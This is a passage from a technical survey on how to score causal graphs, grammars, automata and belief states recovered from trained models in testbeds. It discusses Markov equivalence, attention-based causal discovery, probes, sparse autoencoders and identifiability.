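Wahl and Runge (2024), in *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs*, compare two graphs by the independence statements they imply. Many discovery algorithms infer these statements, but evaluations rarely check them. Their most complete measure, the s/c-metric (for separation and connection), covers every pair of variables and every set of other variables one could hold fixed. It computes the share of statements on which the graphs disagree for each set size, then averages the shares.

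With four variables there are 24 statements. The collider answer gets six of them wrong: two of the 6 statements with nothing held fixed, three of the 12 with one variable held fixed, and one of the 6 with two held fixed. The metric is therefore (2/6 + 3/12 + 1/6) / 3 = 0.25. The number of statements grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the full metric is feasible only for small graphs.

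For each pair of variables without an edge in the extracted graph, the separation distance chooses a set that makes them independent there and tests whether the same set does so in the true graph. It then divides the number of failures by the total number of variable pairs. For CPDAGs, the set can be all variables that might be parents of either one. In the extracted graph A — B → C ← D, the only possible parent for the pair B and D is A. Holding A fixed does not make B and D independent in the true chain, so this pair fails. The sets chosen for the other two unconnected pairs also work in the true chain, so the distance is 1/6.

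An answer that connects every pair of variables implies no independences, so it always passes this test. Designers should therefore also run the comparison from the true graph to the answer and average the two results. Wahl and Runge prove that the resulting symmetric distance is zero exactly when the graphs are Markov equivalent. A faster variant took 0.59 seconds on average for random graphs with 1,000 variables and about 10,000 edges.

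The table adds an answer that has no edge in common with the truth, B → D → A → C.

| Score | D → C → B → A | A → B → C ← D | B → D → A → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHD between DAGs, out of 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Correct arrows against the DAG | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SID, out of 12 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| SHD between CPDAGs, out of 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| AID between CPDAGs, out of 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Symmetric separation distance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
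| s/c-metric | 0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Every score against the DAG ranks the collider answer first, although it is inconsistent with the data. The scores that compare CPDAGs all give the reversed chain a perfect result, but AID also gives one to B → D → A → C, which gets all six pairs wrong. Henckel and colleagues defend this result because someone with either CPDAG would correctly conclude that observations cannot determine any effect. Wahl and Runge object that a CPDAG can then score perfectly even though every DAG in its class is at a nonzero distance from the true DAG. The defence is sound for users who need only causal effects, but a testbed is usually meant to test whether the extractor found the structure, and an AID of zero does not show that it did.

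### Which score to use

The choice depends on what the extracted graph is for:

- **Did the extractor find the class?** Check whether the two CPDAGs are identical, and use the SHD between them for partial credit. Report precision and recall separately for the skeleton and the arrows.
- **Are its claims about independence right?** Use the symmetric separation distance, or the s/c-metric if the graph is small.
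- **Would someone who used it to predict interventions go wrong?** Use AID between CPDAGs, with the precision and recall of the skeleton beside it to catch answers like B → D → A → C. Causal effects can differ between members of a class, so an AID computed from one arbitrarily chosen member is not a substitute.
- **Does the evidence fix the whole DAG?** Interventions can shrink the chain's class to a single member, and SHD and SID against the DAG are then fair. If the only claim is about causal order, AID with ancestors is the better choice.

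A single measure is rarely enough to score a recovered graph. In simulations with random DAGs on 25 variables, Wahl and Runge found that SHD and one of their separation distances were negatively correlated over a wide range of densities, so graphs that scored better on one tended to score worse on the other. They recommend reporting several measures.

### Scoring against the DAG anyway

*Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function* scores against the DAG because users tend to want one. It also proposes a smaller penalty for a wrong direction, since an extractor that reverses an arrow has still found the right pair of variables. The DAG dissimilarity metric it describes penalizes a reversal half as much as other errors. On that metric's scale, where 1 is perfect, the reversed chain gets −0.5 and the collider answer gets 0.5. The smaller penalty does not change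 the ranking, because each reversal counts the same whether or not it creates a collider.

The same paper objects to scores such as the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity, partly because these scores cannot distinguish equivalent DAGs. That property is desirable in a testbed with observational data, because no extractor can identify the right member of the chain's class more than a quarter of the time on average.

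Averaging DAG scores over many generators does not make them fair. Suppose the designers draw the true DAG at random from the four members of the chain's class. An extractor that always returns A → B → C → D has an average SHD of 1.5 from the true DAG. An extractor that always returns A ← B → C ← D also averages 1.5, even though the data refute that graph every time. One that always returns A ← B → C → D averages 1, although the data cannot distinguish that graph from the chain.

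It is still reasonable to want a DAG, but getting one requires evidence that determines the edge directions. Comparing a method that uses such evidence with one that returns only an equivalence class means comparing different types of graph. Henckel and colleagues' software allows this, although even the correct CPDAG can then score badly.

### Hidden common causes

CPDAGs assume that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. Without that assumption, A and B might be correlated because a hidden variable affects both, which researchers write as A ↔ B. Maximal ancestral graphs (MAGs) use both → and ↔. A → B means that A causes B, perhaps indirectly, and A ↔ B means that neither causes the other.

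A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, represents a class of equivalent MAGs, as a CPDAG does for DAGs. It describes each end of an edge separately:

- An arrowhead at B means that B is not a cause of the other variable in any member of the class.
- A tail at B means that B is a cause of the other variable in every member.
- A circle at B means that the members disagree.

For the four-variable chain, allowing hidden common causes increases the class from four graphs to seven. The new members are A ↔ B → C → D, A ← B ↔ C → D and A ← B ← C ↔ D. No mark is the same in all seven, so every mark in the PAG is a circle (A o–o B o–o C o–o D). The collider answer becomes A o–o B o→ C ←o D. The edge B → C in its CPDAG would mean that B causes C, but B o→ C in the PAG means only that C does not cause B, since a hidden variable could be responsible for their correlation.

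Designers who hide variables from the model should therefore work out the true PAG of the remaining variables and score the model's answer against it. SHD still works if it counts every pair of variables whose edge marks differ. Wahl and Runge also define a separation distance for MAGs and PAGs, which chooses the same separating set for every member of a class. AID does not yet cover graphs with hidden variables.

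### Reading graphs from attention

Several studies look for causal structure inside transformers. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* presents ABCD (attention-based causal discovery), which recovers a separate graph for each input sequence. It takes the attention matrix **A** from the deepest layer, treats **AA**ᵀ as the covariance of the input symbols, computes partial correlations from it, and passes them to a discovery algorithm. The algorithm returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which is the right kind of target because it represents an equivalence class of causal graphs. The class is identifiable even when there are hidden common causes, provided the paper's assumptions hold, including faithfulness and a model that represents each symbol uniquely.

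The experiments use film reviews and film recommendations, for which nobody knows the true graph, so they do not test whether ABCD finds that class. They instead measure the size of the explanation, which is the smallest set of words or films that changes the model's prediction when its influence is removed. For reviews of 60 tokens (words or pieces of words), ABCD's explanations averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights directly. Short explanations are useful, but a wrong graph could also produce them.

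A testbed would also expose a difficulty with colliders. Attention weights are always positive, so no entry of **AA**ᵀ is exactly zero when every symbol can attend to every other. But a collider is identified by its two causes being uncorrelated. ABCD can find one only if the correlation is small enough for the statistical test to treat it as zero, and the result may depend on the test's threshold.

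*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to GPT models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It takes this order as the causal order. If the order is correct and there are no hidden common causes, the skeleton and the order together determine the whole DAG. A perfect score against the DAG would then be possible for the chain, but the directions would come from the set-up, as they did in Nichani and colleagues' experiment. Hidden common causes can still leave some edge marks undetermined, so the method returns a PAG.

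A GPT model trained on real games of Othello and chess was given sequences of random legal moves. It was more likely to continue with a legal move when the causal discovery method found a causal structure with high confidence. The confidence score is based on the p-values of the independence tests. This result is evidence that the attention patterns are related to the model's success, but it doesn't show how often the method recovers the correct graph, because a graph with a high confidence score can still be wrong.

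The rules of the board games could provide a partial answer key. In Rohekar and colleagues' example of an Othello opening, the first move flips a disc, which makes the third move possible, and their graph contains the corresponding arrow. A program that implements the rules could list such dependencies for thousands of games and compute the graphs' precision and recall. It would have to count separately the moves that players chose for strategic reasons, since the rules alone don't determine those.

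### Parents of a target in TabPFN

TabPFN is a transformer that predicts one column of a table, the target, from the other columns. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, tested whether TabPFN's attention reveals which columns are direct causes of the target. They generated data from 300 linear causal models and 300 nonlinear ones, each with 5 to 12 variables, and always made the target the last variable in the causal order. They then ranked the other columns by the attention each received from the target.

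The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen parent ranks above a randomly chosen non-parent. Guessing gives 0.5. For the linear models, the AUROC in the eleventh of TabPFN's 12 layers was 0.94 when it predicted categories and 0.98 when it predicted numbers. In the last layer, each direct parent received about 0.28 of the attention, while indirect causes and unrelated columns each received about 0.08.

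The parents were identifiable only because the target came last. A variable's Markov blanket is the smallest set of other variables that makes the rest useless for predicting it. In a DAG, the blanket consists of the variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, and it is the same for all equivalent DAGs. A target that comes last has no children, so its blanket contains only its parents. The AUROC of 0.98 therefore shows that TabPFN's attention picks out the columns needed for prediction, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' description of an approximate Markov boundary. It does not show that attention distinguishes causes from effects.

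Changing the target's position would test that. If the target were B in the chain A → B → C → D, its blanket would consist of its cause, A, and its effect, C. With linear equations, normal noise and no clue from the scale of the variables, the observations could not distinguish the cause from the effect. Li and colleagues gave all variables the same amount of noise, which can leave such a clue, but their preprocessing removes the scale by replacing values with quantiles.

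Results for arrows between the other columns were much weaker. Single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) were close to chance, and a probe that combined all six heads in a layer had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, because those arrows differ between equivalent graphs. In the four-variable chain, three of the 12 possible arrows are true. An extractor that recovered the skeleton perfectly but gave both directions of each edge the same score would have an AUROC of 0.83. Without the CPDAG of each generator, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.68 and 1 comes from missing information and how much from a weak extractor.

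AUROC can also be high when most of the reported arrows are false. With 30 variables and 30 true arrows, 840 of the possible arrows are false. An extractor that reports 90% of the true arrows and 5% of the false ones returns 27 correct arrows and 42 incorrect ones, for a precision of 39%, while its AUROC is above 0.9. Average precision, which summarises precision at different thresholds, reveals this problem. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports both measures for causal information decoded from TabPFN's internal representations. The decoder beat statistical baselines on both, but its average precision fell as the number of variables increased.

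### A hidden cause in small transformers

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) removed the clue that order provides. Their generator is the fork Y₁ ← X → Y₂. It sets X to plus or minus with equal probability, and each child matches X with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. It then writes the three values as symbols in random order. They trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each to predict the next symbol. For each model, they withheld from training the cases in one context where X came after both children, so the model had to infer X from its effects without having seen such a case in that context.

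The models learned that the two children of X are independent once X is known. When a model had seen X and one child, changing X shifted its prediction for the other child by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.60 for a perfect predictor. Changing the first child shifted that prediction by no more than the model's ordinary error.

This pattern was identifiable, but the fork was not, because it is equivalent to the two chains with X in the middle. The models could learn that X plays a different role from the other two variables, and their internal representations of the symbols do separate X from the others. But they could not learn from the data that X is the common cause. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge general limits on recovering causes. Their figure of 0.56 measures the models' predictions rather than the success of an extractor, since the test compares the models' behaviour with the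 true probabilities and does not require a method to return a graph.

Mohammadpour and Franke also distinguish causal processes inside a model from those that produced its data. They argue that earlier experiments, including those of Nichani and colleagues and the ABCD study, blur this distinction because they were designed so that attention between positions matches the assumed data-generating process. The criticism applies most clearly to Nichani and colleagues, whose generator copied information between fixed positions. A graph read from such a model may describe how the network moves information or how the data arose, and the score is the same either way. Shuffling the symbols, as Mohammadpour and Franke did, separates the two because a symbol's position no longer indicates its causal role.

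## Scoring recovered grammars and automata

A program can quickly compute the CPDAG of a causal graph, so checking whether an answer belongs to the right class is easy. Grammars are harder to compare. An answer can match the true grammar in some respects and differ in others, and for some kinds of grammar no program can always decide whether two grammars generate the same set of strings.

### What an answer has to reproduce

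A grammar with one nonterminal, S, and two equally likely rules, S → aS and S → a, generates the strings a, aa, aaa and so on. A string of n symbols has probability (1/2)ⁿ. The table lists four targets for an extractor, from coarse to fine. An answer that meets one target also meets those above it. For each target, the last column gives an answer that meets it but no finer one.

| Target | What must agree | Example answer |
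|---|---|---|
| Same strings | the set of strings that the grammar can generate | S → aS (probability 0.9), S → a (0.1) |
| Same string probabilities | also the probability of each string | S → Sa, S → a |
| Same trees up to renaming | also the tree behind each string, apart from the names of nonterminals | T → aT, T → a |
| Same named rules | everything | S → aS, S → a |

The first answer generates the right strings, but their average length is 10 symbols instead of 2. Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also assign the same trees up to renaming.

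A model trained on text alone learns about the grammar only through the string probabilities. The equivalence class is therefore the set of grammars that meet the second target. The text does not determine the two finer targets unless designers also supply the trees or restrict the candidate grammars so that only one structure fits.

Another possible target, between the second and the third, is the shape of each tree. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, define this as what remains after removing the names of the tree's nonterminals. Two grammars can produce the same shapes without being renamings of each other. In the small grammar for sentences such as "dogs chase cats", the rules S → N P and P → V N use one category, N, for both nouns. An extractor might return S → N₁ P and P → V N₂,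 where N₁ and N₂ each produce "dogs" or "cats" with equal probability. Both grammars produce the same sentences with the same probabilities and shapes. The text can't show whether there is one noun category or two, because the same words fill both positions equally often.

### Same text, different trees

The rules S → aS and S → Sa build trees that branch in opposite directions. The first grammar groups the string aaaa as a(a(aa)), and the second groups it as ((aa)a)a. A span is a stretch of text that one nonterminal covers. Excluding single-symbol spans, the first tree has the spans 1–4, 2–4 and 3–4, and the second has 1–4, 1–3 and 1–2. They share only the span that covers the whole string.

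Span F1 turns this comparison into a score by combining precision and recall, counted over spans instead of edges:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall are both 1/3, so F1 is 1/3. For a string of n symbols, F1 is 1/(n − 1), which approaches zero as strings get longer, although the two grammars give every string the same probability. Some evaluations leave out the span of the whole string because every tree contains it, and in those F1 is 0.

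Span F1 also rewards overclaiming. Suppose the designers choose between the two grammars at random. On strings of four symbols, an extractor that always returns S → aS gets an F1 of 1 half the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average of 2/3. A more careful extractor returns only the whole-string span and leaves the rest of the grouping open. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is always 1/2. The extractor that guesses scores higher, although it has no more information.

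Designers can avoid this by scoring only the spans that all grammars in the class share, just as a CPDAG keeps only the arrows that all members of its class share. They need a list of the grammars in the class, which they can make before training if they use a small set of candidate grammars.

### Which comparisons a program can settle

Automata are the easiest case. A finite automaton without probabilities recognises a regular language, and each regular language has exactly one smallest deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states. This automaton is therefore a canonical form for the coarsest target, and a program can find it by merging states that allow the same continuations. For strings of one or more a's, it has one state before the first a and a second state that loops to itself on each further a. The grammars S → aS | a and S → Sa | a (the bar separates alternatives)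 both lead to this automaton.

Probabilistic automata can also be compared exactly. The probability of a string is a product of matrices, one for each symbol, with a vector at either end. Two probabilistic automata with m and n states agree on every string if they agree on all strings shorter than m + n. There may be exponentially many such strings, but linear algebra can test agreement in polynomial time without checking them all. Designers who use automata can therefore decide whether an answer gives every string the right probability.

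No algorithm can decide in every case whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings. A program could test longer and longer strings until it found one that only one of the grammars generates, but it would never stop if the grammars were equivalent. There is also no known general method for comparing the string probabilities of two context-free grammars.

Designers can restrict the family of grammars or settle for an estimate from samples. One restriction is to forbid recursion, so that no nonterminal can appear inside its own expansion. Nandakumar and colleagues note that such grammars generate finite languages, which a program could in principle compare string by string. But Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that their hardest grammar, which has no recursion, generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings. Comparing languages of that size still requires either a proof about the rules or a sample.

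### Estimating agreement from samples

Sampled precision and recall are common measures for inferred grammars. In *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars*, Arefin, Rahman and Csallner (2025) measure precision by generating 1,000 strings from the inferred grammar and counting how many the real parser accepts. They measure recall by counting how many held-out valid programs the inferred grammar accepts.

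Precision and recall are formally defined as the number of strings that the two languages share, divided by the number in each language. These ratios are undefined when the languages are infinite, so they have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates depend on how the strings are chosen. For example, a grammar that is wrong only on deeply nested programs will score well on a sample that contains few of them. If the parser accepts all 1,000 strings in a sample, we can be about 95% confident that less than 0.3% of strings drawn the same way are invalid.

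Precision and recall ignore probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence includes them. If P(x) is the probability of string x under the true grammar and Q(x) is its probability under the answer, then

KL = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

A program can estimate this sum by drawing strings from the true grammar and averaging the logarithm. The sum is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal. The answer that continues with probability 0.9 has perfect precision and recall against the original grammar, but its KL divergence is 1.02 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero for S → Sa | a, although its trees differ from those of the original grammar.

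The KL divergence is infinite if the answer gives zero probability to any string the true grammar can generate. Extracted grammars often miss a rare rule, so designers should either report the share of missed strings separately and compute the divergence on the rest, or spread a little probability over all strings first.

### What black-box inference recovers

Arefin, Rahman and Csallner study black-box grammar inference, which recovers a grammar from a few sample programs and a parser that accepts or rejects any string. An extractor could use the same methods on a trained network, with the network in place of the parser, if it had a rule for turning the network's probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

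The tools look for pieces of text that can replace each other. In a small programming language called *while*, for example, `a == b` and `true` can replace each other without the parser rejecting the program. A tool can then put both under one nonterminal and continue with larger pieces. Arefin and colleagues' tool, NatGI, uses a language model to suggest which neighbouring symbols to group and what to call the new nonterminals. To save time, it checks each merge on at most 100 strings, so it accepts some wrong merges.

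The table gives average results for ten small benchmarks and three large languages (Lua, C and MySQL). TreeVada and Kedavra are earlier tools.

| Tool | Precision, small | Recall, small | F1, small | Precision, large | Recall, large | F1, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVada | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Kedavra | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| NatGI | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

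Kedavra did not finish on any of the large languages within 24 hours. NatGI has the best F1 on these languages. Its grammar for C accepts 90% of real programs, but only 39% of the strings it generates are valid, so it is too broad. TreeVada's grammar for C is too narrow, since it accepts only 23% of real programs, although 88% of the strings it generates are valid. Designers should report both percentages, because F1 alone does not show whether a grammar is too narrow or too broad.

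The results for *while* show that these scores reveal little about a grammar's structure. TreeVada, Kedavra and NatGI all reached 100% precision and recall. Yet TreeVada's grammar has more than 20 nonterminals, with names like t6716, compared with four in the reference grammar. Kedavra's grammar builds the condition of an if-statement from two parts instead of giving it a single nonterminal.

Arefin and colleagues treat these differences as a matter of readability and prefer NatGI's grammar, which uses names such as "boolexpr" and "numexpr". Readable names help programmers, but they should earn no credit in a testbed. The parser's answers contain no information about names, so the language model must have supplied them from its general knowledge of programming languages.

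### Allen-Zhu and Li's layered grammars

The main grammars in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments have a root, five hidden levels with three nonterminals each, and three visible symbols. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level. In the easiest grammar, each nonterminal has two rules, and neighbouring symbols within a rule always differ. In the hardest grammar, each nonterminal has three or four rules, and neighbouring symbols can be the same. Its median string has 247 symbols.

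Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 86 million parameters on 4.9 billion symbols of text. To test whether the models had learned the language, they gave a model the first 50 symbols of a new string, or none, and had it generate the rest. Generation accuracy is the share of the resulting strings that the grammar can generate. They checked each string by dynamic programming, which works out which nonterminals can produce each short span and then combines the results for longer spans.

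Generation accuracy resembles precision, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating one valid string. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also tested for variety. In 20,000 samples, the sequences that a symbol produced four levels below it did not repeat. This suggests at least 20,000², or 400 million, possible sequences, which is more than the number of parameters in the model.

They also measured the KL divergence between the grammar's next-symbol probabilities and the model's. For a standard GPT-2 architecture, the average per symbol was 0.00008 on the easiest grammar and 0.00455 on the hardest. A version whose attention uses the relative positions of symbols reduced the average on the hardest grammar to 0.00043. The divergence adds up along a string, so 0.00455 per symbol comes to about 1.1 over 247 symbols. With natural logarithms, this means that the standard model gives a typical string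 roughly a third of its true probability, while the version with relative attention gives it about 90%.

High generation accuracy is easier to reach on some grammars than on others. Allen-Zhu and Li also built a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with parse trees. The grammar's sentences average 28 symbols, and a model with only 135,000 parameters reached about 95% accuracy on it. Models that small could not learn the hardest layered grammar.

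These measures all compare the model with the grammar, so they do not score an extractor. They are useful checks before extraction, because an extractor cannot recover structure that the model did not learn.

### What the probes read

The probes for nonterminals took the activations of the model's last layer as input. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes to predict, for each position and level, whether a nonterminal's span ended there.

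For each prediction, the probe combines linear functions of the activations at all positions in the string. The position weights do not depend on the text, so the whole probe is linear. It needs the whole string because the first few symbols are often not enough to identify the nonterminals they belong to. At the end of a span, however, the activation at that position or its immediate neighbours was enough to identify the nonterminal.

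The table shows the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar, in percent. Level 6 is just above the text, and level 2 is just below the root.

| Level | Nonterminal, GPT-2 | Nonterminal, relative attention | Nonterminal, untrained | End of span, GPT-2 | End of span, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 | 100 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 98.3 | 85.6 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 44.6 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
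| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 59.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 68.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

The results for nonterminals are strong at every level. Those for the ends of spans are harder to interpret. Each string has only two or three level-2 spans, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 99% of the time in a string of 247 symbols. Precision and recall for the ends would be more informative than accuracy.

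High accuracy at single positions doesn't guarantee correct trees either. At level 5, an accuracy of 98.3% leaves about four mistakes in a string of 247 symbols, which has around 40 spans at that level. One misplaced boundary can make the spans on both sides of it wrong. To claim that an extractor recovers trees, designers should assemble the predictions into trees and compute span F1.

### 7,776 names for one grammar

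Swapping the names of two nonterminals throughout a grammar does not change the text it generates. With three nonterminals on a level, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign the names. Five hidden levels therefore give 6⁵ = 7,776 versions of the same grammar, or fewer if some renamings leave the rules unchanged. If all the versions are distinct and the designers choose one at random, an extractor working only from the text can return the exact named rules at most once in 7,776 attempts on average.

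The probes avoid this problem because Allen-Zhu and Li trained them on the true labels, and any other names for those labels would have worked just as well. Their accuracy shows that the structure is decodable, but not that an extractor could discover it. Measuring how much of the structure the probes themselves compute requires control tasks.

An extractor that works without labels assigns arbitrary names to its categories, so designers should match them to the true names before scoring. Suppose a level has 300 spans in the test strings, 100 for each of its three nonterminals, and the extractor names its categories X, Y and Z. The designers count how often each of X, Y and Z coincides with each true nonterminal, try all six ways of pairing them, and keep the pairing with the most agreements. If the best pairing agrees on 280 spans, the label accuracy is 93%. For larger sets of labels, the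 Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

The pairing has to be the same for every string, because a renaming applies to the grammar as a whole. It should also be one-to-one. If several of the extractor's categories could count as the same nonterminal, an extractor could get a perfect score by giving every span its own category. But the one-to-one condition is too strict for the grammar with two noun categories. Only one of N₁ and N₂ can be paired with N, so an answer that fits the text perfectly is marked wrong on one word in three. To correct for this, designers can merge categories that behave identically, then match the names.

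Once the names match, the designers can also compare the rules directly and report their precision and recall. This test is stricter than label accuracy because a rare rule may hardly affect the labels in a sample.

### Strings with more than one tree

Allen-Zhu and Li chose layered grammars for their "canonical representation". In these grammars, the whole string almost always determines which nonterminal produced each symbol, but a short piece of the string usually does not.

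An appendix describes two further families of grammars without this property. They allow rules that replace a symbol with just one other symbol, so branches can have different lengths, and one string can have several trees. The models learned to generate such strings almost perfectly, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not probe them, because most symbols no longer had a unique correct label. For another family, they allowed only one nonterminal per level to have a rule of that kind. They also generated a few strings from each candidate grammar and discarded the grammar if any string had more than one tree. Probes worked well on this family.

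These checks show that a string has only one tree under the grammar the designers used, but a different grammar might generate the same text with different trees. For example, S → aS | a and S → Sa | a generate the same strings, and each grammar gives every string exactly one tree, but the trees branch in opposite directions. To show that the trees are identifiable, designers would have to prove that no other candidate grammar fits the text. Fixed levels and short rules reduce the number of alternatives, but Allen-Zhu and Li do not prove that only renamings remain.

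### Finding structure without labels

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a fragment of English. At least 99% of the strings the transformers generated were valid. The researchers looked for grammatical structure in the transformers' activations using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, without grammatical labels.

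Some of the features corresponded to real properties of the grammars. One was active only on adjectives, and another was active in arithmetic whenever exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string. But the results depended heavily on technical settings. To test the autoencoders, Menon and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured what share of the strings the model generated were still valid. For arithmetic, the share ranged from almost 100% to zero, depending on how they scaled the activations and reconstructions.

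They then fixed the value of a feature to see how the model's output changed. Changing the arithmetic feature had no effect on how many expressions the model wrote, and changing the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the proportion of adjectives. A feature can therefore closely match a part of the grammar even though the model's predictions do not depend on it. This matters for claims about the model's mechanism, but not necessarily for learning about the grammar.

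Theoretical work has gone further than probes and features towards recovering a grammar itself. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) gives an algorithm that infers the rules of layered grammars. The rules are random, and each replaces a symbol with two or three others. Each training sentence is labelled with the symbol at the top of its tree.

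The algorithm measures how pairs of neighbouring symbols correlate with these labels. If two pairs come from the same nonterminal, their correlations have the same shape, so the algorithm can group pairs by nonterminal. It handles triples in a similar way, after subtracting the part of the correlation due to pairs. It then replaces each group with a new symbol and repeats one level up.

Parley and colleagues prove that the inference steps recover the rules "up to permutation of parent labels" when the number of symbols per level is very large and the correlations are known exactly. This is the right target because the data don't determine the names of the intermediate symbols. However, the evidence includes the labels at the top, which a model trained on text alone doesn't receive.

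The same analysis predicts how much data a deep network needs:

P* ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

Here L is the number of levels, v is the number of symbols per level, p₂ is the probability of using a two-symbol rule, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per nonterminal. For example, with one two-symbol rule and v three-symbol rules per nonterminal, the required data should grow as v². Parley and colleagues tested this prediction with convolutional networks and transformers, and the learning curves for different values of v lined up when they divided the amount of data by it.

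The match suggests that the networks rely on the same statistics as the algorithm. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured how well the networks predicted the labels and did not extract rules from the networks. Nandakumar and colleagues construct a transformer that represents each nonterminal in a linear subspace of its activations, for grammars of fixed depth in which all rules for a nonterminal have the same length. They set the weights by hand, so their proof shows that such a representation can exist but not that training will find it.

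### Belief states as a target

Designers can avoid arbitrary names by scoring what the hidden structure implies about future text. Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* for hidden Markov models (HMMs), which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. They note that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same distribution of strings.

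Their target is the belief state, meaning the probabilities that an observer who knows the HMM would assign to its hidden states after reading the text so far. If b is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and Tˣ is the matrix of probabilities for moving between states while emitting x, then the new belief after seeing x is

b′ = bTˣ / (sum of the entries of bTˣ)

One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: it emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer starts with no idea which step comes next and sees a 1. The 1 is twice as likely to have come from the fixed step as from the random one. The observer therefore assigns probability 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the 0. If the following symbol is also 1, only the first possibility remains, and the observer knows the state exactly.

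A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. After the text 10, this observer considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely to come next. After 1101, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the symbol after it is certain to be 0 only in the second case.

For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a three-state HMM whose belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the HMM's output, then used linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the 64 activations in the last layer. The predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The fine detail was missing early in training and when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

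Different HMMs for the same strings can have different belief states, so it matters which changes affect the score:

- **Renaming the hidden states** only reorders the probabilities. The triangle may turn or flip, but the score stays the same.
- **Switching to an equivalent HMM of minimal size** can stretch or tilt the picture. The probability of any future text is a linear function of the belief. If neither HMM has more states than it needs for these linear predictions, an invertible linear map converts the beliefs of one into those of the other. A linear regression that fits one set perfectly can then fit the other perfectly too, although the size of an imperfect fit's errors may change.
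- **Splitting a state into copies that behave identically** adds probabilities that may have no bearing on future text. A model can predict perfectly without representing them, so the regression may fail through no fault of the model or the extractor.
- **Changing the string probabilities** generally changes the target, as it should.

Designers should therefore remove redundant states before computing the beliefs. They could instead use the probabilities of future strings as the target, since these are the same for every equivalent HMM. Either way, they fit the regression to targets computed from the true process. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, the regression tests whether the information is decodable.

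In other experiments, Shai and colleagues found that the last layer did not represent the belief states well and that the information was spread over earlier layers. They suggest that, just before it produces its output, the model can merge beliefs that lead to the same next-symbol prediction. An extractor that reads only the last layer could then miss distinctions the model makes in earlier layers, so designers should fit the regression to all layers together.

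Shai and colleagues also say they tested only whether the transformer represents the belief states, not whether it updates them as the formula requires. One could test this by changing the activations to encode a different belief and checking whether the later predictions change to match. Menon and colleagues' arithmetic feature failed a test of this kind.

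## Designing data that makes the generator identifiable

Testbed designers choose both the generator and the evidence regime, so they can often avoid the problem of equivalent answers. If the regime leaves only one candidate in each equivalence class, exact recovery is a fair test and the best possible score is 100%. Every way of achieving this reveals something to the model or the extractor, and designers need to know what it reveals.

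### A known order

The simplest method is to fix an order of the variables and allow arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. Markov equivalent DAGs connect the same pairs of variables, and the order permits only one direction for each pair, so two different DAGs that respect the order are never equivalent. Four variables allow 543 DAGs in 185 equivalence classes, but only 64 of the DAGs respect a given order, each in a different class.

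A known order also makes extraction easier. If the equations are linear and every variable has some noise, an extractor can regress each variable on all the earlier ones. The earlier variables with nonzero coefficients are its parents.

The drawback of a known order is that it determines the directions, so an extractor that is given the order and finds the skeleton gets every arrow right. Designers should therefore report the skeleton's precision and recall and not present the directions as a discovery. They should also state whether the extractor is given the order. Without it, the task is harder, and an extractor may reasonably return A — B — C — D for the chain A → B → C → D.

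### Interventions on the chain

Without a known order, the chain has three equivalent alternatives. An intervention can rule some of them out, but which ones depends on the variable chosen. In the table, the true generator is the chain, and the model receives observations plus an intervention on one variable.

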